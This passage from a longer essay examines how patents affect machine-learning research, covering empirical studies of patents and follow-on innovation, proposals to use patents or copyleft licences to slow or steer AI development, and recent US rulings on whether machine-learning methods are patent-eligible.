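Most programmers never find out whether their work infringes a patent. Company lawyers often advise them not to look, because knowing about a patent can count against a defendant under the rules on increased damages and inducement.

Open-source developers have another reason for caution, because they discuss their work on public mailing lists. If a message about a new feature names a patent that might cover it, the message will stay in a searchable archive, where the patent owner's lawyers can find it years later. Some developers therefore advise one another never to discuss particular patents in public.

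The advice not to read patents has limits. A team that reads a patent and records a credible reason for thinking it invalid can better answer a charge of bad faith than a team that read it and did nothing. The Supreme Court also held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that a person who believes a patent very probably exists, and deliberately avoids confirming it, can count as knowing about it for the purpose of induced infringement.

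If enough people ignore patents and enough owners tolerate it, the calculation about fifty licences no longer applies, because the project starts work without asking for any of them. But this works only until an owner sends a letter. After that, the project knows about the patent, as does anyone else who reads the letter.

The habit also weakens a standard justification for patents, that the disclosure they require spreads knowledge. Engineers cannot learn much from patents their lawyers tell them not to read. Google's transformer patent suggests that knowledge in machine learning spreads through papers instead. Its front pages list the research paper on the transformer, dated 12 June 2017, and an earlier Google patent application by Noam Shazeer that the patent office published in November 2018. Anyone who relied on patent documents would have learned of the design about 17 months after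 the paper came out.

### Would companies keep more secrets without patents?

Defenders of patents can argue that patents make companies more open even if few engineers read them. National Law Review's *“Delete All IP law”?* (2025), a reply to the technology executives Jack Dorsey and Elon Musk, argues that temporary monopolies encourage companies to disclose inventions and bring them to market. On this view, a company that could not patent a new training method would have more reason to hide it. If it did, outsiders could not use the method or check whether it was safe.

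The dates of the transformer filings fit this argument. Google filed its first application, a provisional one, on 23 May 2017, about three weeks before the paper came out. It could then publish without losing its chance of a patent, even in countries where inventors must apply before making an invention public. But Geoffrey Hinton's group posted its first paper on dropout in July 2012, before the first patent filing that December. The prospect of a patent may have made it easier for Google to publish the transformer paper, but Hinton's group evidently did not need it to publish on dropout.

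Patents can also encourage temporary secrecy. Calvin and Leung cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that companies competing for patents may share less of their unfinished research, since a rival could use it to reach a patentable result first. They also note that companies in a litigious industry could stop publishing code for fear of exposing infringement.

The National Law Review commentary observes that leading AI companies depend less on patents than on secret model weights and training data, which competitors find nearly impossible to reconstruct. It concludes that small companies need patents more than the giants do. But the observation also counts against the idea that patents bring secrets into the open, because these companies kept their most valuable assets secret even though they could apply for patents. Abolishing patents would probably change little about how they treat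 weights and data. It might matter more for methods that a rival could work out from the finished product, because secrecy cannot protect those for long.

### What scientists report

Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without patents, but researchers have found better comparisons in other fields, especially biomedicine, where Heller and Eisenberg had warned of an anticommons.

The most direct way to find out whether patents stop research is to ask scientists. Walsh, Cho and Cohen (2005), in *Patents, Material Transfers and Access to Research Inputs in Biomedical Research*, posted a questionnaire in autumn 2004 to 1,125 randomly chosen biomedical researchers at universities, hospitals, non-profit institutes and government laboratories. They received 414 replies, a response rate of 40% after excluding people who had retired, died or moved. No respondent had stopped a project because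 of somebody else's patent in the previous two years, and only about 1% had been delayed by more than a month.

Of the 381 respondents who said whether they had used patented knowledge, 32 believed they had. Four of the 32 changed their approach, and five finished an experiment more than a month late. Of the 23 who reported what they paid for the patented technology, 22 paid no fee and one paid no more than $100.

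By a common rule of thumb, zero cases among about 400 people is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/400, or 0.75%, over two years. This assumes that respondents resembled nonrespondents. Walsh and colleagues compared the two groups and found similar numbers of patents per person, although nonrespondents were slightly more productive and somewhat more likely to hold a patent.

Walsh and colleagues thought that patents had so little effect largely because researchers ignored them. Only 5% regularly checked for patents on what they used. Institutions had warned 22% of respondents to respect patents, but only 5.9% of them checked, compared with 4.5% of the rest. In a smaller survey published in 2009, 77 of 85 scientists had not checked for patents on a single research tool in five years, although most doubted that any research exemption protected them. Respondents to this survey also thought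 that the spread of intellectual property was bad for research. The two surveys therefore differ on the harm, but both found that hardly anyone checks.

These findings are good evidence against premise 7 as it applies to research inside a laboratory, but weaker evidence about valuable, heavily patented fields, which AI now resembles. Walsh and colleagues separately surveyed people working on three proteins that interested large drug companies. About 3% of the 93 academics in this group had stopped a project because of a patent.

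The studies offer weaker support still for a project that distributes what it makes. Walsh and colleagues surveyed laboratory scientists and did not try to measure whether patents prevented anyone from turning discoveries into products. Studies of clinical diagnostic testing, where the research is also a commercial service, suggest that owners enforce their patents more often there and that laboratories are more likely to give up. An AI project that releases a widely used model for free would fall between the laboratory scientist and the testing laboratory.

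Rebecca Eisenberg, who had helped introduce the anticommons idea, reconsidered it in *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?* (2008) in light of surveys from the United States, Germany and other countries. The title contains two possible reasons why patents rarely stop research: scientists do not comply with them, and owners do not enforce them. Researchers who need to know in advance that their project can continue could not rely on either.

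### Control over materials and data

The same scientists had much more trouble obtaining research materials from one another. In the survey by Walsh and colleagues, 19% of academics said that their most recent request for a material, such as a cell line, had failed. Of all such requests, 8% led to the research stopping for more than a month. About one scientist in 14 abandoned a project each year because another academic had not supplied something. Competition between laboratories significantly affected whether a request succeeded, but a patent on the material did not.

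*Where excludability matters* (2007), which studied 507 academic biomedical researchers, likewise found that patents had little effect on access to knowledge, but other people's materials and unpublished data were harder to get. Cohen and Walsh (2008), in *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research*, concluded that academic researchers exclude others mainly by keeping secrets or withholding materials, and rarely with patents.

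This difference arises because a scientist who infringes a patent can carry on until the owner notices and acts, whereas a scientist who needs a cell line cannot begin until somebody sends it. In AI, the closest equivalents to cell lines are model weights, training data and access to computers. An outside group can implement a patented training method from a published paper, but it cannot reproduce a company's secret weights.

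Two studies of human genes make a similar comparison, but cover products as well as research. The company Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the genome. Celera used contracts to control its data on the genes it sequenced first for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them too. During that time, companies had to negotiate a licence to use the data commercially. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared these genes with genes that had been public from the start. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%, and the gap persisted after the restrictions ended.

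Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, then examined patents on genes. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, because inventors tend to patent genes that already look valuable, which would bias a simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. They found that patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or products.

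The contrast may arise because anyone could read a patented gene's sequence, while Celera's contracts restricted access to the data. But the studies differ in other ways, and findings about genes may not apply to AI training methods. If the contrast does carry over, the conditions that AI companies attach to using their models deserve at least as much attention as their patents.

### Evidence that patents slow later work

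Other studies found that patents do some harm to research. Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, used the delay between publishing a discovery and receiving a patent on it. They collected 340 articles published in *Nature Biotechnology* between 1997 and 1999. For 169 of them, the US patent office later granted a patent on the same discovery, on average 37.5 months after publication. Each of these discoveries was therefore public for some years without a patent and some years with one, while its quality stayed the same.

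Citations to an article change with age anyway, so Murray and Stern compared the patented articles with unpatented ones from the same journal:

effect = (change in citations to patented articles after the grant) − (change in citations to comparable unpatented articles).

Murray and Stern found that citations to patented articles were 9% to 17% lower than expected after the patent was granted. The decline grew over the years after the grant and was clearest for articles with authors in the public sector. As an invented example, suppose that a typical unpatented article falls from 20 citations a year to 17, while a patented one falls from 20 to 15 after the grant. Without the patent, the second article would also have been expected to fall to 17, so its citations are 2/17, or about 12%, lower than expected.

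Scientists hardly ever check for patents, so it is puzzling that a patent grant should affect them. Some may hear about the patent from its owner. Harvard's patent on the Oncomouse, a mouse genetically engineered to develop cancer, became notorious because DuPont, which held the licence, demanded rights in later inventions and wanted to review publications that used the mouse. Other scientists may choose a different topic at the start, which they would not report in a survey as a delayed project. Murray and Stern were cautious about the mechanism. Fewer citations may also mean that scientists kept using a discovery but mentioned it less, so the figure is not a reliable measure of the share of research that patents prevented.

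*Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2014) is the study closest to AI in subject matter. It examines what happens to later work when the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, strikes a patent down. The court assigns judges to cases at random, and some judges invalidate patents more readily than others. Galasso and Schankerman used this random variation to separate the effect of losing the patent from the effect of its quality. Simply comparing struck-down patents with surviving ones would not separate the two, because weak patents may differ from strong ones in how much later work they would have led to anyway.

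In the five years after a patent was no longer in force, later patents cited the invention about 50% more often on average, according to Equitable Growth's *How patents might hold back innovation*. A patent that stayed in force therefore kept citations about a third below the level they would otherwise have reached (1/1.5 ≈ 0.67). The effect was concentrated in computers, electronics and medical instruments. Galasso and Schankerman found no such effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies.

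The whole effect came from patents owned by large companies, and small firms built on the inventions once those patents were gone. This is the most serious evidence against the view that patents rarely matter, because a small AI project faces the same kind of owner in a related industry. It also suggests why the biomedical surveys may be too reassuring about software.

However, the result does not transfer directly to AI. Very few patents reach an appeals court, and those that do are probably more valuable and more bitterly disputed than most, so the effect of an ordinary patent is likely to be smaller. Galasso and Schankerman also measured later work by counting citations in new patents, so their count would miss an open project that publishes everything and patents nothing, whether or not it succeeded.

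In *Entry and Patenting in the Software Industry*, Iain Cockburn and Megan MacGarvie (2011) measured whether companies start selling a new kind of program, which depends less on citations. They studied 27 narrowly defined software markets between 1990 and 2004. Other things being equal, a 10% increase in the number of patents relevant to a market reduced the rate of entry by 3% to 8%. Companies that held relevant patents were more likely to enter than those that didn't, which fits the argument that a newcomer needs something to trade.

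This study covers sellers, and volunteers who write free software do not enter a market in the same sense. But they often depend on companies to package the software, run it for customers and build products on it. If patents discourage some of those companies, researchers could develop a safer training method without interference and still find that fewer products use it.

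## The case for using patents to slow or steer AI

Cockburn and MacGarvie found that patents keep companies out of software markets, which suggests that people who think AI is advancing too fast to be safe could use patents to hold it back. Some have proposed that those who care about safety should hold the patents themselves, and either slow AI down by refusing licences or steer it by attaching conditions to them.

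Patents are attractive partly because they restrict methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, notes that proposals for controlling AI usually rely on computing power and security. It asks what else might work and how to discourage research on better algorithms, which can reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs and so weaken any limit on chips. The agenda suggests discouraging this research through rules, funding and social norms. The idea of using patents comes mostly from online forums.

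### Buying patents in order to refuse licences

The author of *Patent Trolling to Save the World*, a forum post, admits to knowing next to nothing about patent law, but describes a plan clearly enough to test:

1. A researcher thinks of a method that would make AI more profitable and more dangerous, and patents it before anyone else does.
2. The researcher applies to a non-profit, explaining why the method is both profitable and harmful. The non-profit buys the patent, probably at a discount, because the researcher shares its aims.
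3. The non-profit gives nobody a licence.
4. If a company uses the method anyway, the non-profit sues and asks for an injunction.

The post's example is FlashAttention, a way of running transformers faster by moving less data in and out of a chip's slower memory. The author argues that if an activist had patented it, transformers would be much slower, AI would earn less, and fewer researchers would work on AI. This assumes that nobody would have found another way to avoid the same memory traffic. FlashAttention rearranges a known calculation, so engineers would have had good reason to look for an arrangement the patent didn't cover.

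The author answers three objections. The first is that patents expire after 20 years, so patenting an idea more than 20 years early would only bring the technology forward. The author thinks, however, that people invent most profitable things within 20 years of their becoming possible. The second is that a research exemption might protect academics, to which the author replies that research industry cannot use tends to dwindle. The third is that US patents do not apply abroad, but the author argues that they would still matter because the US leads in AI.

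The last reply is the weakest. In *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant pointed out that the main rival of the US is unlikely to respect its patents. Patents that slow AI in only one country may mainly change which country is ahead. Even within the US, the law allows the federal government and its contractors to use a patented invention for government work, and the owner can only seek compensation.

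### Secret methods and old ideas

The plan's author had no answer to the problem of secrecy, and conceded that AI laboratories could probably use a patented method without anyone finding out. The same problem came up in *Could patent trolling delay AI timelines*, a forum question about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, could pursue such a strategy. The respondent, who worked on AI and held a few software patents, thought that a useful patent must be hard to work around and must cover something outsiders can detect, and that most methods that matter for safety fail the second test.

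They suggested patenting applications instead, since anyone can see that a company offers automatic translation or a self-driving car. But they doubted that MIRI was especially good at predicting applications. Such a patent would also restrict only the product, so the company could still train the more capable system behind it.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how states could restrain advanced AI, a state that wants to slow AI or steer it towards certain safety techniques must be able to monitor training within its borders, especially if it wants high assurance. A government could inspect laboratories to do this, whereas a patent owner has no right of inspection. The owner can demand documents once a lawsuit is under way, but first needs enough evidence to bring one.

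Prior art, meaning what was already public before the application, limits what an activist could patent. A participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues were using neural networks to predict the next word in 2000. Nobody could validly patent that general idea today, so an activist could patent only narrower improvements, which are easier to avoid.

Another drawback of patenting real improvements is that it makes them public. A commenter on the original plan added that if activists began suing, AI laboratories might build defensive patent portfolios, and so disclose methods they now keep secret. In a reply, someone who appears to be the plan's author accepted this argument and gave up the idea for AI, but remained curious about other fields such as animal welfare.

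Another commenter suggested that activists could get round this problem by patenting many untested ideas, since US applicants do not have to build an invention before they patent it. The activists would do no dangerous research and could sue whoever made one of the ideas work. However, a patent application must fully disclose even an untested idea. The LessWrong discussion cites *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1853), in which Samuel Morse had claimed every use of electric current to print characters at a distance, by whatever machinery. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because it covered methods that Morse had neither invented nor described. A patent on a vague idea for better AI would risk being rejected for the same reason, while one with enough detail to survive might help other people build the system.

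### What fifty patents could achieve

The odds for a single patent are poor, but an owner can hold many. Suppose that a patent has a 50% chance of surviving a validity challenge, that the owner has a 40% chance of proving that a leading laboratory uses the method, that there is a 50% chance that the laboratory has no easy substitute, and that a judge would grant an injunction in 20% of such cases. If these are independent, the chance that the patent takes away a method the laboratory needs is

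0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02.

With 50 such patents, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. This is the calculation about fifty licences from the point of view of the patent owner, who needs only one success.

The weak point is again the assumption that the patents succeed or fail independently. If courts refuse injunctions to this kind of owner, every patent in the portfolio fails. If the chance that courts grant them is 20%, the chance that at least one patent succeeds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.9^50), or about 20%, and buying more patents cannot raise it above 20%. The probabilities are invented, but the calculation shows why the law on injunctions matters more to this plan than the size of the portfolio.

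Even a successful plan would also be expensive and have limited effect. The commenter who raised disclosure thought the non-profit would need hundreds of millions of dollars before laboratories changed their behaviour, and observed that decades of patent trolling had not deterred talented young people from going into technology. The author replied that philanthropists could provide the money. Even then, an injunction would stop one laboratory from using one method, and that laboratory could continue training with other methods.

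### Whether a court would order a halt

An owner that licenses nobody avoids one of MercExchange's difficulties in *eBay*, because it has never offered to license its patent for a fee. But to get an injunction, it must still show an irreparable injury to itself, and a general danger to humanity may not count. It must also persuade a judge that the public interest favours switching off a product that many people use.

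Recent events have made the outcome harder to predict. In October 2025 a jury found that Samsung had wilfully infringed wireless patents owned by Collision Communications, which makes no products, and awarded $445.5 million. The Justice Department's antitrust division and the patent office then told the court that continuing infringement could irreparably harm even an owner that makes no products. BakerHostetler's *Second Time's The Charm?* (2026) summarises their argument that every patent is unique and that a judge who sets a royalty for future use has to speculate about future markets.

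The judge nevertheless refused an injunction in May 2026. Akhlaghi (2026), in *Why Collision v. Samsung Is Actually A Win For Patent Owners*, stresses that Collision lost on the balance of hardships and the public interest, and that the judge accepted that a patent owner without products might win an injunction in another case. In August, a former chief judge of the Federal Circuit, several law professors and a group of start-ups backed Collision's continuing bid for an injunction (Davis, 2026, *Michel, Startups Back Injunction Bid In Samsung Patent Case*).

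EFF opposes the government's campaign. In *The Justice Department Wants To Give Patent Trolls More Power*, Mullin (2026) argues that a patent on one feature of a smartphone should not let its owner threaten the whole product line. A safety group that hoarded patents would want this power, but if the courts granted it, every other patent owner would have it too, including those that might sue an open AI project.

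Patent litigation may also be too slow. The person who answered the question about MIRI warned that it takes years, so if AI improved very quickly "by the time litigation is over, so is the game". A preliminary injunction, which a court can issue before trial, would be faster. But National Law Review's *Preliminary Injunction?* explains that in July 2026 the Federal Circuit reversed one in a dispute over insulated truck doors, because there were substantial questions about whether the defendant's door infringed. A laboratory with good lawyers could probably raise such questions about most machine-learning patent claims.

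### Licences with conditions, and a body to enforce them

Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed a more moderate approach in the journal *Science*, called Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement, or CAITE. It would let people use AI models and data freely if they follow ethical rules. Copyleft licences, familiar from free software, let anyone reuse a work but require them to apply the same terms to whatever they make from it.

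Schmit and Wagner describe the arrangement in *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (Undark, 2023). Developers would own the rights in their models and training datasets and release them under a CAITE licence. The licence might require users to assess and disclose the risks of their applications, label deepfakes, and report any bias they discover. Developers would give a single quasi-governmental body the power to enforce their licences. It could fine offenders, issue guidance, recall harmful models and reward whistleblowers. Schmit and Wagner call this body a "troll for good" because it would support itself by enforcing rights, as a patent troll does, but would answer to the community of AI developers.

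The enforcement body addresses a known weakness. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an earlier proposal for licences that forbid harmful uses of AI, acknowledged that licences are useful only if somebody enforces them, and that many developers are volunteers with few resources to do so.

Companies could refuse to use anything under a CAITE licence. Schmit and Wagner reply that the more developers join, the more shared models and data a holdout gives up, until it can hardly compete. This pressure could work on a small company that depends on other people's models, but it is less likely to work on the largest laboratories, which train their own. Schmit and Wagner leave open who would run the body and where it would sit.

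There may also be no copyright to license. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably does not cover model weights, because they are functional numbers. Without copyright, a copyleft licence on a model loses most of its force. It may survive as a contract, but someone who gets the weights elsewhere could ignore it. By late 2024 no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, although people had openly used image generators to make sexual images that the licences forbade. Because the companies can afford lawyers, Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains the lack of lawsuits. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are wrong.

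Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2026), in *The case for contextual copyleft*, start from the training data instead. Their licence covers open-source code, which copyright does protect, and extends its obligations to any generative model trained on that code. That extension depends on whether developers need the copyright owner's permission to train on the code.

AI creates another problem for copyleft because it can rewrite programs cheaply. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that people complied with copyleft largely because it cost less than writing their own version. It cites version 7.0 of Chardet, a program that detects how text is encoded, as the first prominent case of AI making such a rewrite practical.

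A patent would fill both gaps, because it binds people who never agreed to its terms and still applies when the code is rewritten. CAITE enforces its terms the way patent trolls do, but it would be stronger if it also held patents.

Biology offers a precedent. The Broad Institute, which owns foundational patents on the gene-editing technique CRISPR, licensed it to the chemical company Monsanto with restrictions, according to BioEdge's *Using patents to restrict harmful applications of CRISPR*. Monsanto could not use it for sterile seeds, tobacco products or gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population. Monsanto would have found it hard to sell a forbidden seed in secret, whereas an AI company can hide how it trained a model. AI also has no single set of patents that everyone clearly needs. Google's transformer patents come closest, and there is no sign that Google has tried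 to attach safety conditions to them.

Critics of ethical licensing object that it makes patent holders gatekeepers. *Bioethics of Patents and Licensing* responds that licence conditions can follow a society's own principles, including religious law. That is harder for AI because one licence might have to suit users in many countries who disagree about what is harmful.

### Fewer owners to persuade, and more depending on each

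The steering proposals work best when few people hold the rights. In *Intellectual property of AI and existential risk in general*, a post on an effective-altruism forum, WillPearson (2024) observed that tight intellectual property laws reduce the number of people who must coordinate to control a dangerous technology, but can also create bottlenecks for technologies that would reduce the risk. One commenter, who advises clients on AI risk and had seen the issue in court, thought that tight rights usually harm risk reduction and make it harder to get companies to reveal their risks.

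Slowing AI and steering it call for different patterns of patent ownership. Scattered ownership slows AI more than single ownership does, as the royalty model based on Cournot's work shows, but it hinders cautious and careless builders alike. A single owner could license its patents for free to careful projects and refuse others, but whether it did so would depend on its aims. Owners can also pool their patents to encourage AI development. SAIL, a new group that shares patents on foundation models, wants its members to invest in AI with confidence, according to ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first ever patent licensing group*.

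Even a well-meaning patent holder would struggle to block only dangerous methods. Training on human ratings makes a language model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model more useful and so more profitable. A patent holder who refused licences to slow the industry would also deprive safety researchers of the method. The holder could license only those researchers, but any model they released would spread the method to everyone else. Refusing licences would also mostly restrict people who obey the law, and could leave AI development to people who ignore it.

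People who fear patents, people who think they rarely matter and people who want to use them disagree mainly about:

- whether courts would uphold patents on machine-learning methods that builders cannot easily replace;
- whether owners would detect infringement and sue, and whether judges would then stop the work or only award money;
- whether the law excuses research, which would protect a safety group's experiments and a reckless laboratory's alike;
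- whether private licences and pledges can keep methods open, or make users follow safety conditions;
- whether secrecy, contracts and control over models and data restrict safety research more than patents do.

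## Whether machine learning methods can be validly patented

A defendant sued for patent infringement can argue that the patent should never have been granted, and nobody is liable for infringing an invalid claim. In the United States, a machine-learning method can be validly patented only if it is an eligible kind of invention, is new and not obvious, has a human inventor, and is described well enough for a skilled person to carry it out. The argument that patents endanger an open project assumes that some patents pass all these tests (premise 3). Most of the recent court rulings on AI patents have depended on eligibility.

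### From Benson to Alice

Section 101 of the Patent Act allows patents on any new and useful process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter. The Supreme Court reads exceptions into it for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. Mathematical formulas count as abstract ideas, which can make machine learning methods hard to patent, because training a model consists of calculations.

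In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a claim to a method of converting numbers from binary-coded decimal, in which each decimal digit has its own group of bits, into ordinary binary. The method had no substantial practical use except on a computer, so a patent on it would in effect have been a patent on the formula. In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the Court allowed a claim to a process for moulding rubber. A computer repeatedly recalculated the curing time from the temperature inside the mould, using a well-known equation, and opened the press at the right moment. The claim covered only this process, so others could still use the equation for other things.

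Training a neural network resembles the conversion in Benson, since both take in numbers and put out numbers, but it can also resemble the press in Diehr, because it may make a machine work better.

The present test comes from *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the last of four eligibility cases that the Court decided between 2010 and 2014, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court’s Patent Drought Leaves Key Debates Unresolved*. Alice's patents covered a computerised middleman that lets a financial trade through only if both sides can pay. The test has two steps:

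1. Does the claim as a whole concern an abstract idea, or one of the other exceptions?
2. If so, do its elements, separately or in combination, add an "inventive concept" that makes it significantly more than a patent on the idea itself?

Alice lost at both steps, because using a middleman is an old business practice and an ordinary computer added nothing inventive. For software, the first step often depends on whether the claim improves how a computer works or merely uses a computer as a tool. Bloomberg Law reports that the director of the Patent Office called the case law "confusing", while several academics concluded that courts had applied the test predictably.

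### What the Federal Circuit has ruled

*Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (April 2025) was the first case in which the Federal Circuit decided whether applying established machine learning to a new kind of data is eligible for a patent. Recentive owned four patents on scheduling live events and on "network maps", which determine what each television station shows. The steps of one representative claim were to take in data such as ticket prices and venue availability, train a model repeatedly on past events, generate a schedule, and update it when the data change. The patents allowed "any suitable machine learning technique". Recentive conceded that it was not claiming machine learning itself.

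The court held all four patents ineligible. Judge Timothy Dyk wrote that repeated training is "incident to the very nature of machine learning" and so does not improve it (opinion reprinted with Recentive's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Guy, Stavinoha and colleagues, 2025). Applying an abstract idea in a new field does not make it less abstract, and neither does using it to do a human task faster. At the second step, Recentive said its inventive concept was using machine learning to produce and update optimised schedules, but the court held that this was the abstract idea itself. The court limited its holding to patents that apply generic machine learning to new data without disclosing improvements to the models, and said machine learning may produce eligible inventions.

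Recentive's lawyers objected that much of the skill in machine learning lies in choosing data, selecting features and adapting a model to a hard problem. They also argued that because models find solutions through training, an inventor cannot always explain an improvement as a series of steps. The objection has some merit, since it takes skill to get a standard model to work on unfamiliar data. But it helps Recentive little, because its patents left most of those choices to the reader. An inventor who found that a particular way of preparing the data made training work could claim that method.

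*Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute v. Amazon* (February 2026) extended the rule to an older kind of AI. The university and its licensee had sued over Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. According to Dinsmore & Shohl's *Natural Language Processing Patent Invalidated as Subject Matter Ineligible*, the main claim covers taking a user's question in ordinary language, searching databases that include one with information such as past cases or keywords, showing the result, and working out combinations of the database's objects. The university said its advance was processing language with case-based reasoning, which resolves ambiguities by consulting past examples.

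The court found this abstract for the same reason as in *Recentive*. According to IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Affirms Section 101 Ineligibility of AI Patent in Win* (2026), the university argued at the second step that nobody had used case-based reasoning for language before. The judges replied that the argument concerned novelty and did not supply an inventive concept. The university also called its database unconventional, but the patent described such databases as well known, and the university produced no evidence to rebut Amazon's expert.

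Davis (2026) reported in *Fed. Circ. Grapples With AI Patent Eligibility In Amazon Case* that the judges at the hearing seemed wary of making all AI unpatentable. The ruling is nonprecedential, so it does not bind later panels. Crouch notes in *The Recentive Ratchet* that Judge Dyk wrote both opinions.

The patent claim in *Columbia v. Gen Digital* (March 2026), a computer security case, resembles a method an AI safety group might use to monitor a model. It covers running at least part of a program in an emulator (software for running a program under observation), comparing a function call (an action the program requests) with a model of normal calls, and flagging the call if it is anomalous. The model of normal calls combines at least two models from different computers. A jury had awarded Columbia University $185 million against the maker of Norton antivirus software, and the trial judge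 had multiplied the damages by 2.6, to about $481 million.

The Federal Circuit threw out the judgment. As *Trustees of Columbia University v. Gen Digital Inc* (Dyk, 2026) explains, Columbia relied on improvements that its claims did not require. One was saving effort by emulating only selected parts of a program, but the claims' phrase "at least a portion" also covers emulating the whole program. Another was making the models differ at random so that an attacker could not imitate them, which the patent describes but does not claim. Columbia admitted that the remaining feature, dividing work among several computers, was an abstract idea. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide, at the second step, whether the model of function calls was conventional. Columbia had sued in 2013, and more than twelve years later the eligibility of its claims was still undecided.

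In *Dental Monitoring v. Align* (July 2026), the court considered whether specialised training data can make a patent claim valid. Dental Monitoring had sued Align, the maker of Invisalign aligners. One of its patent claims covered photographing a patient's aligner with a mobile phone, training a "deep learning device" on more than 1,000 images of teeth, and using the device to estimate the gap between tooth and aligner. Dental Monitoring argued that this measured the fit more precisely and objectively than was previously possible.

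*Dental Monitoring SAS v. Align Technology, Inc* (Lourie, 2026) rejects the argument because nothing in the claim required a measurement beyond an orthodontist's ability. According to the patents, the device could be one of many existing neural networks, including some made by Google or Microsoft. Training such a network on particular images did not make it less generic. This ruling is also nonprecedential, but a different judge wrote it, which suggests the approach is not unique to Judge Dyk.

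### The Patent Office and Desjardins

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has meanwhile become more receptive to machine learning patents. Its leading decision, *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), concerned an application by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for a way to train a model on a new task without catastrophic forgetting, in which the model forgets an old task as it learns the new one.

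A method that the same researchers published with others in 2017, elastic weight consolidation, shows how this can work. It trains the model to minimise

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

L_new measures the model's errors on the new task. For each parameter i, θᵢ is its current value, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it. The number λ sets how strongly the method protects the old task. With λ = 1, moving a parameter 0.2 away from θᵢ* adds a penalty of 0.2 if Fᵢ is 10, but only 0.002 if Fᵢ is 0.1. The model therefore learns the new task mainly by changing parameters that matter little to the old one.

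All of this is mathematics, and an appeal panel within the Office had rejected the claims as abstract. A review panel that included the Office's director, John Squires, reversed that rejection in September 2025. It agreed that the claims recited a mathematical concept but found that they put it to practical use by improving the model itself. *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025), a memo on revisions to the examiners' manual, lists the benefits: the model keeps what it has learned, and the system needs less storage and is less complex. The important words in the claim required adjusting the parameters for the second task "while protecting performance" on the first.

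The researchers did not get their patent, however, because the claims remained rejected as obvious, according to the USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision addressing AI*. The panel treated this as evidence that the other legal tests can stop bad patents. IPWatchdog's *Squires’ Application of Section 101 in Ex parte Desjardins Bodes Well* (2025) quotes the panel's view that novelty, obviousness and adequate disclosure "should be the focus of examination".

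The decision became binding within the Office in November 2025, and the manual changed the next month. Examiners must now consider a claim as a whole and may not dismiss its elements as generic computer parts without asking whether they improve the technology. The application must describe the improvement in enough detail for a skilled person to recognise it, and the claim must include the steps that produce it. Glass and Keane (2026) reported in July that the Office had also updated its guidance on eligibility declarations, in which applicants submit evidence that their invention is eligible. Law360's *Patent Eligibility Bulletin New USPTO Guidance And AI Risks* (2026) describes the new guidance as particularly relevant to fields such as software and AI, where applicants often have to argue about eligibility.

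### Why the Office and the court disagree

The Office and the Federal Circuit disagree less about whether machine learning is eligible than Kiklis (2026) claims in *USPTO-Fed. Circ. Split Complicates Machine Learning Patents*, which says they give completely different answers. *Recentive* and *Dental Monitoring* concerned ordinary models in new fields, while *Desjardins* concerned a change to training itself, and *Recentive* expressly left open whether such changes are eligible. Both bodies also say that an improvement must be reflected in the claim.

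The Patent Office finds machine learning claims eligible more readily than the Federal Circuit does. In *Desjardins*, the Office relied on claim language that describes a result, better performance on one task without losing performance on another. The Federal Circuit has repeatedly rejected claims that state a result without the steps for reaching it, and it might have rejected these too. It decides eligibility afresh and need not follow the Office's guidance. Legal 500's *AI Patent Claims* (2026) therefore warns applicants that *Desjardins* does not prove that similar claims would survive in court.

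The Supreme Court could settle the matter but keeps declining to. It refused Recentive's petition on 8 December 2025, according to the docket in *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025). *Justices Skip 2 Patent Cases, 1 Trade Secret Dispute* (Schliep, 2026) reported another refusal on eligibility in October 2026. *High Court Refuses To Hear 2 More Patent Eligibility Appeals* (Davis, 2026) reported that the Court turned away two more patent owners on 16 November, leaving in place victories for Target in one case and for Siemens and GlobalFoundries in the other. Both appeals concerned computer-related inventions, as the title of Brachmann's *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis* (2026) indicates.

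A refusal does not mean the justices agree with the lower court. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Declines Tackling Important Machine Learning Patent Case* notes that the Court gave no reasons in *Recentive* and may have thought the facts unsuitable. But refusals leave the Federal Circuit's approach in force. Four days after the November refusals, the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling against two patents on digital identity verification, as Weld (2026) reported in *Fed. Circ. Affirms Fraud Detection Patents Are Abstract*.

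Because of this split, the Office may issue patents that a court would later strike down. Until someone pays to challenge such a patent in court, its owner can still send demand letters to an open project.

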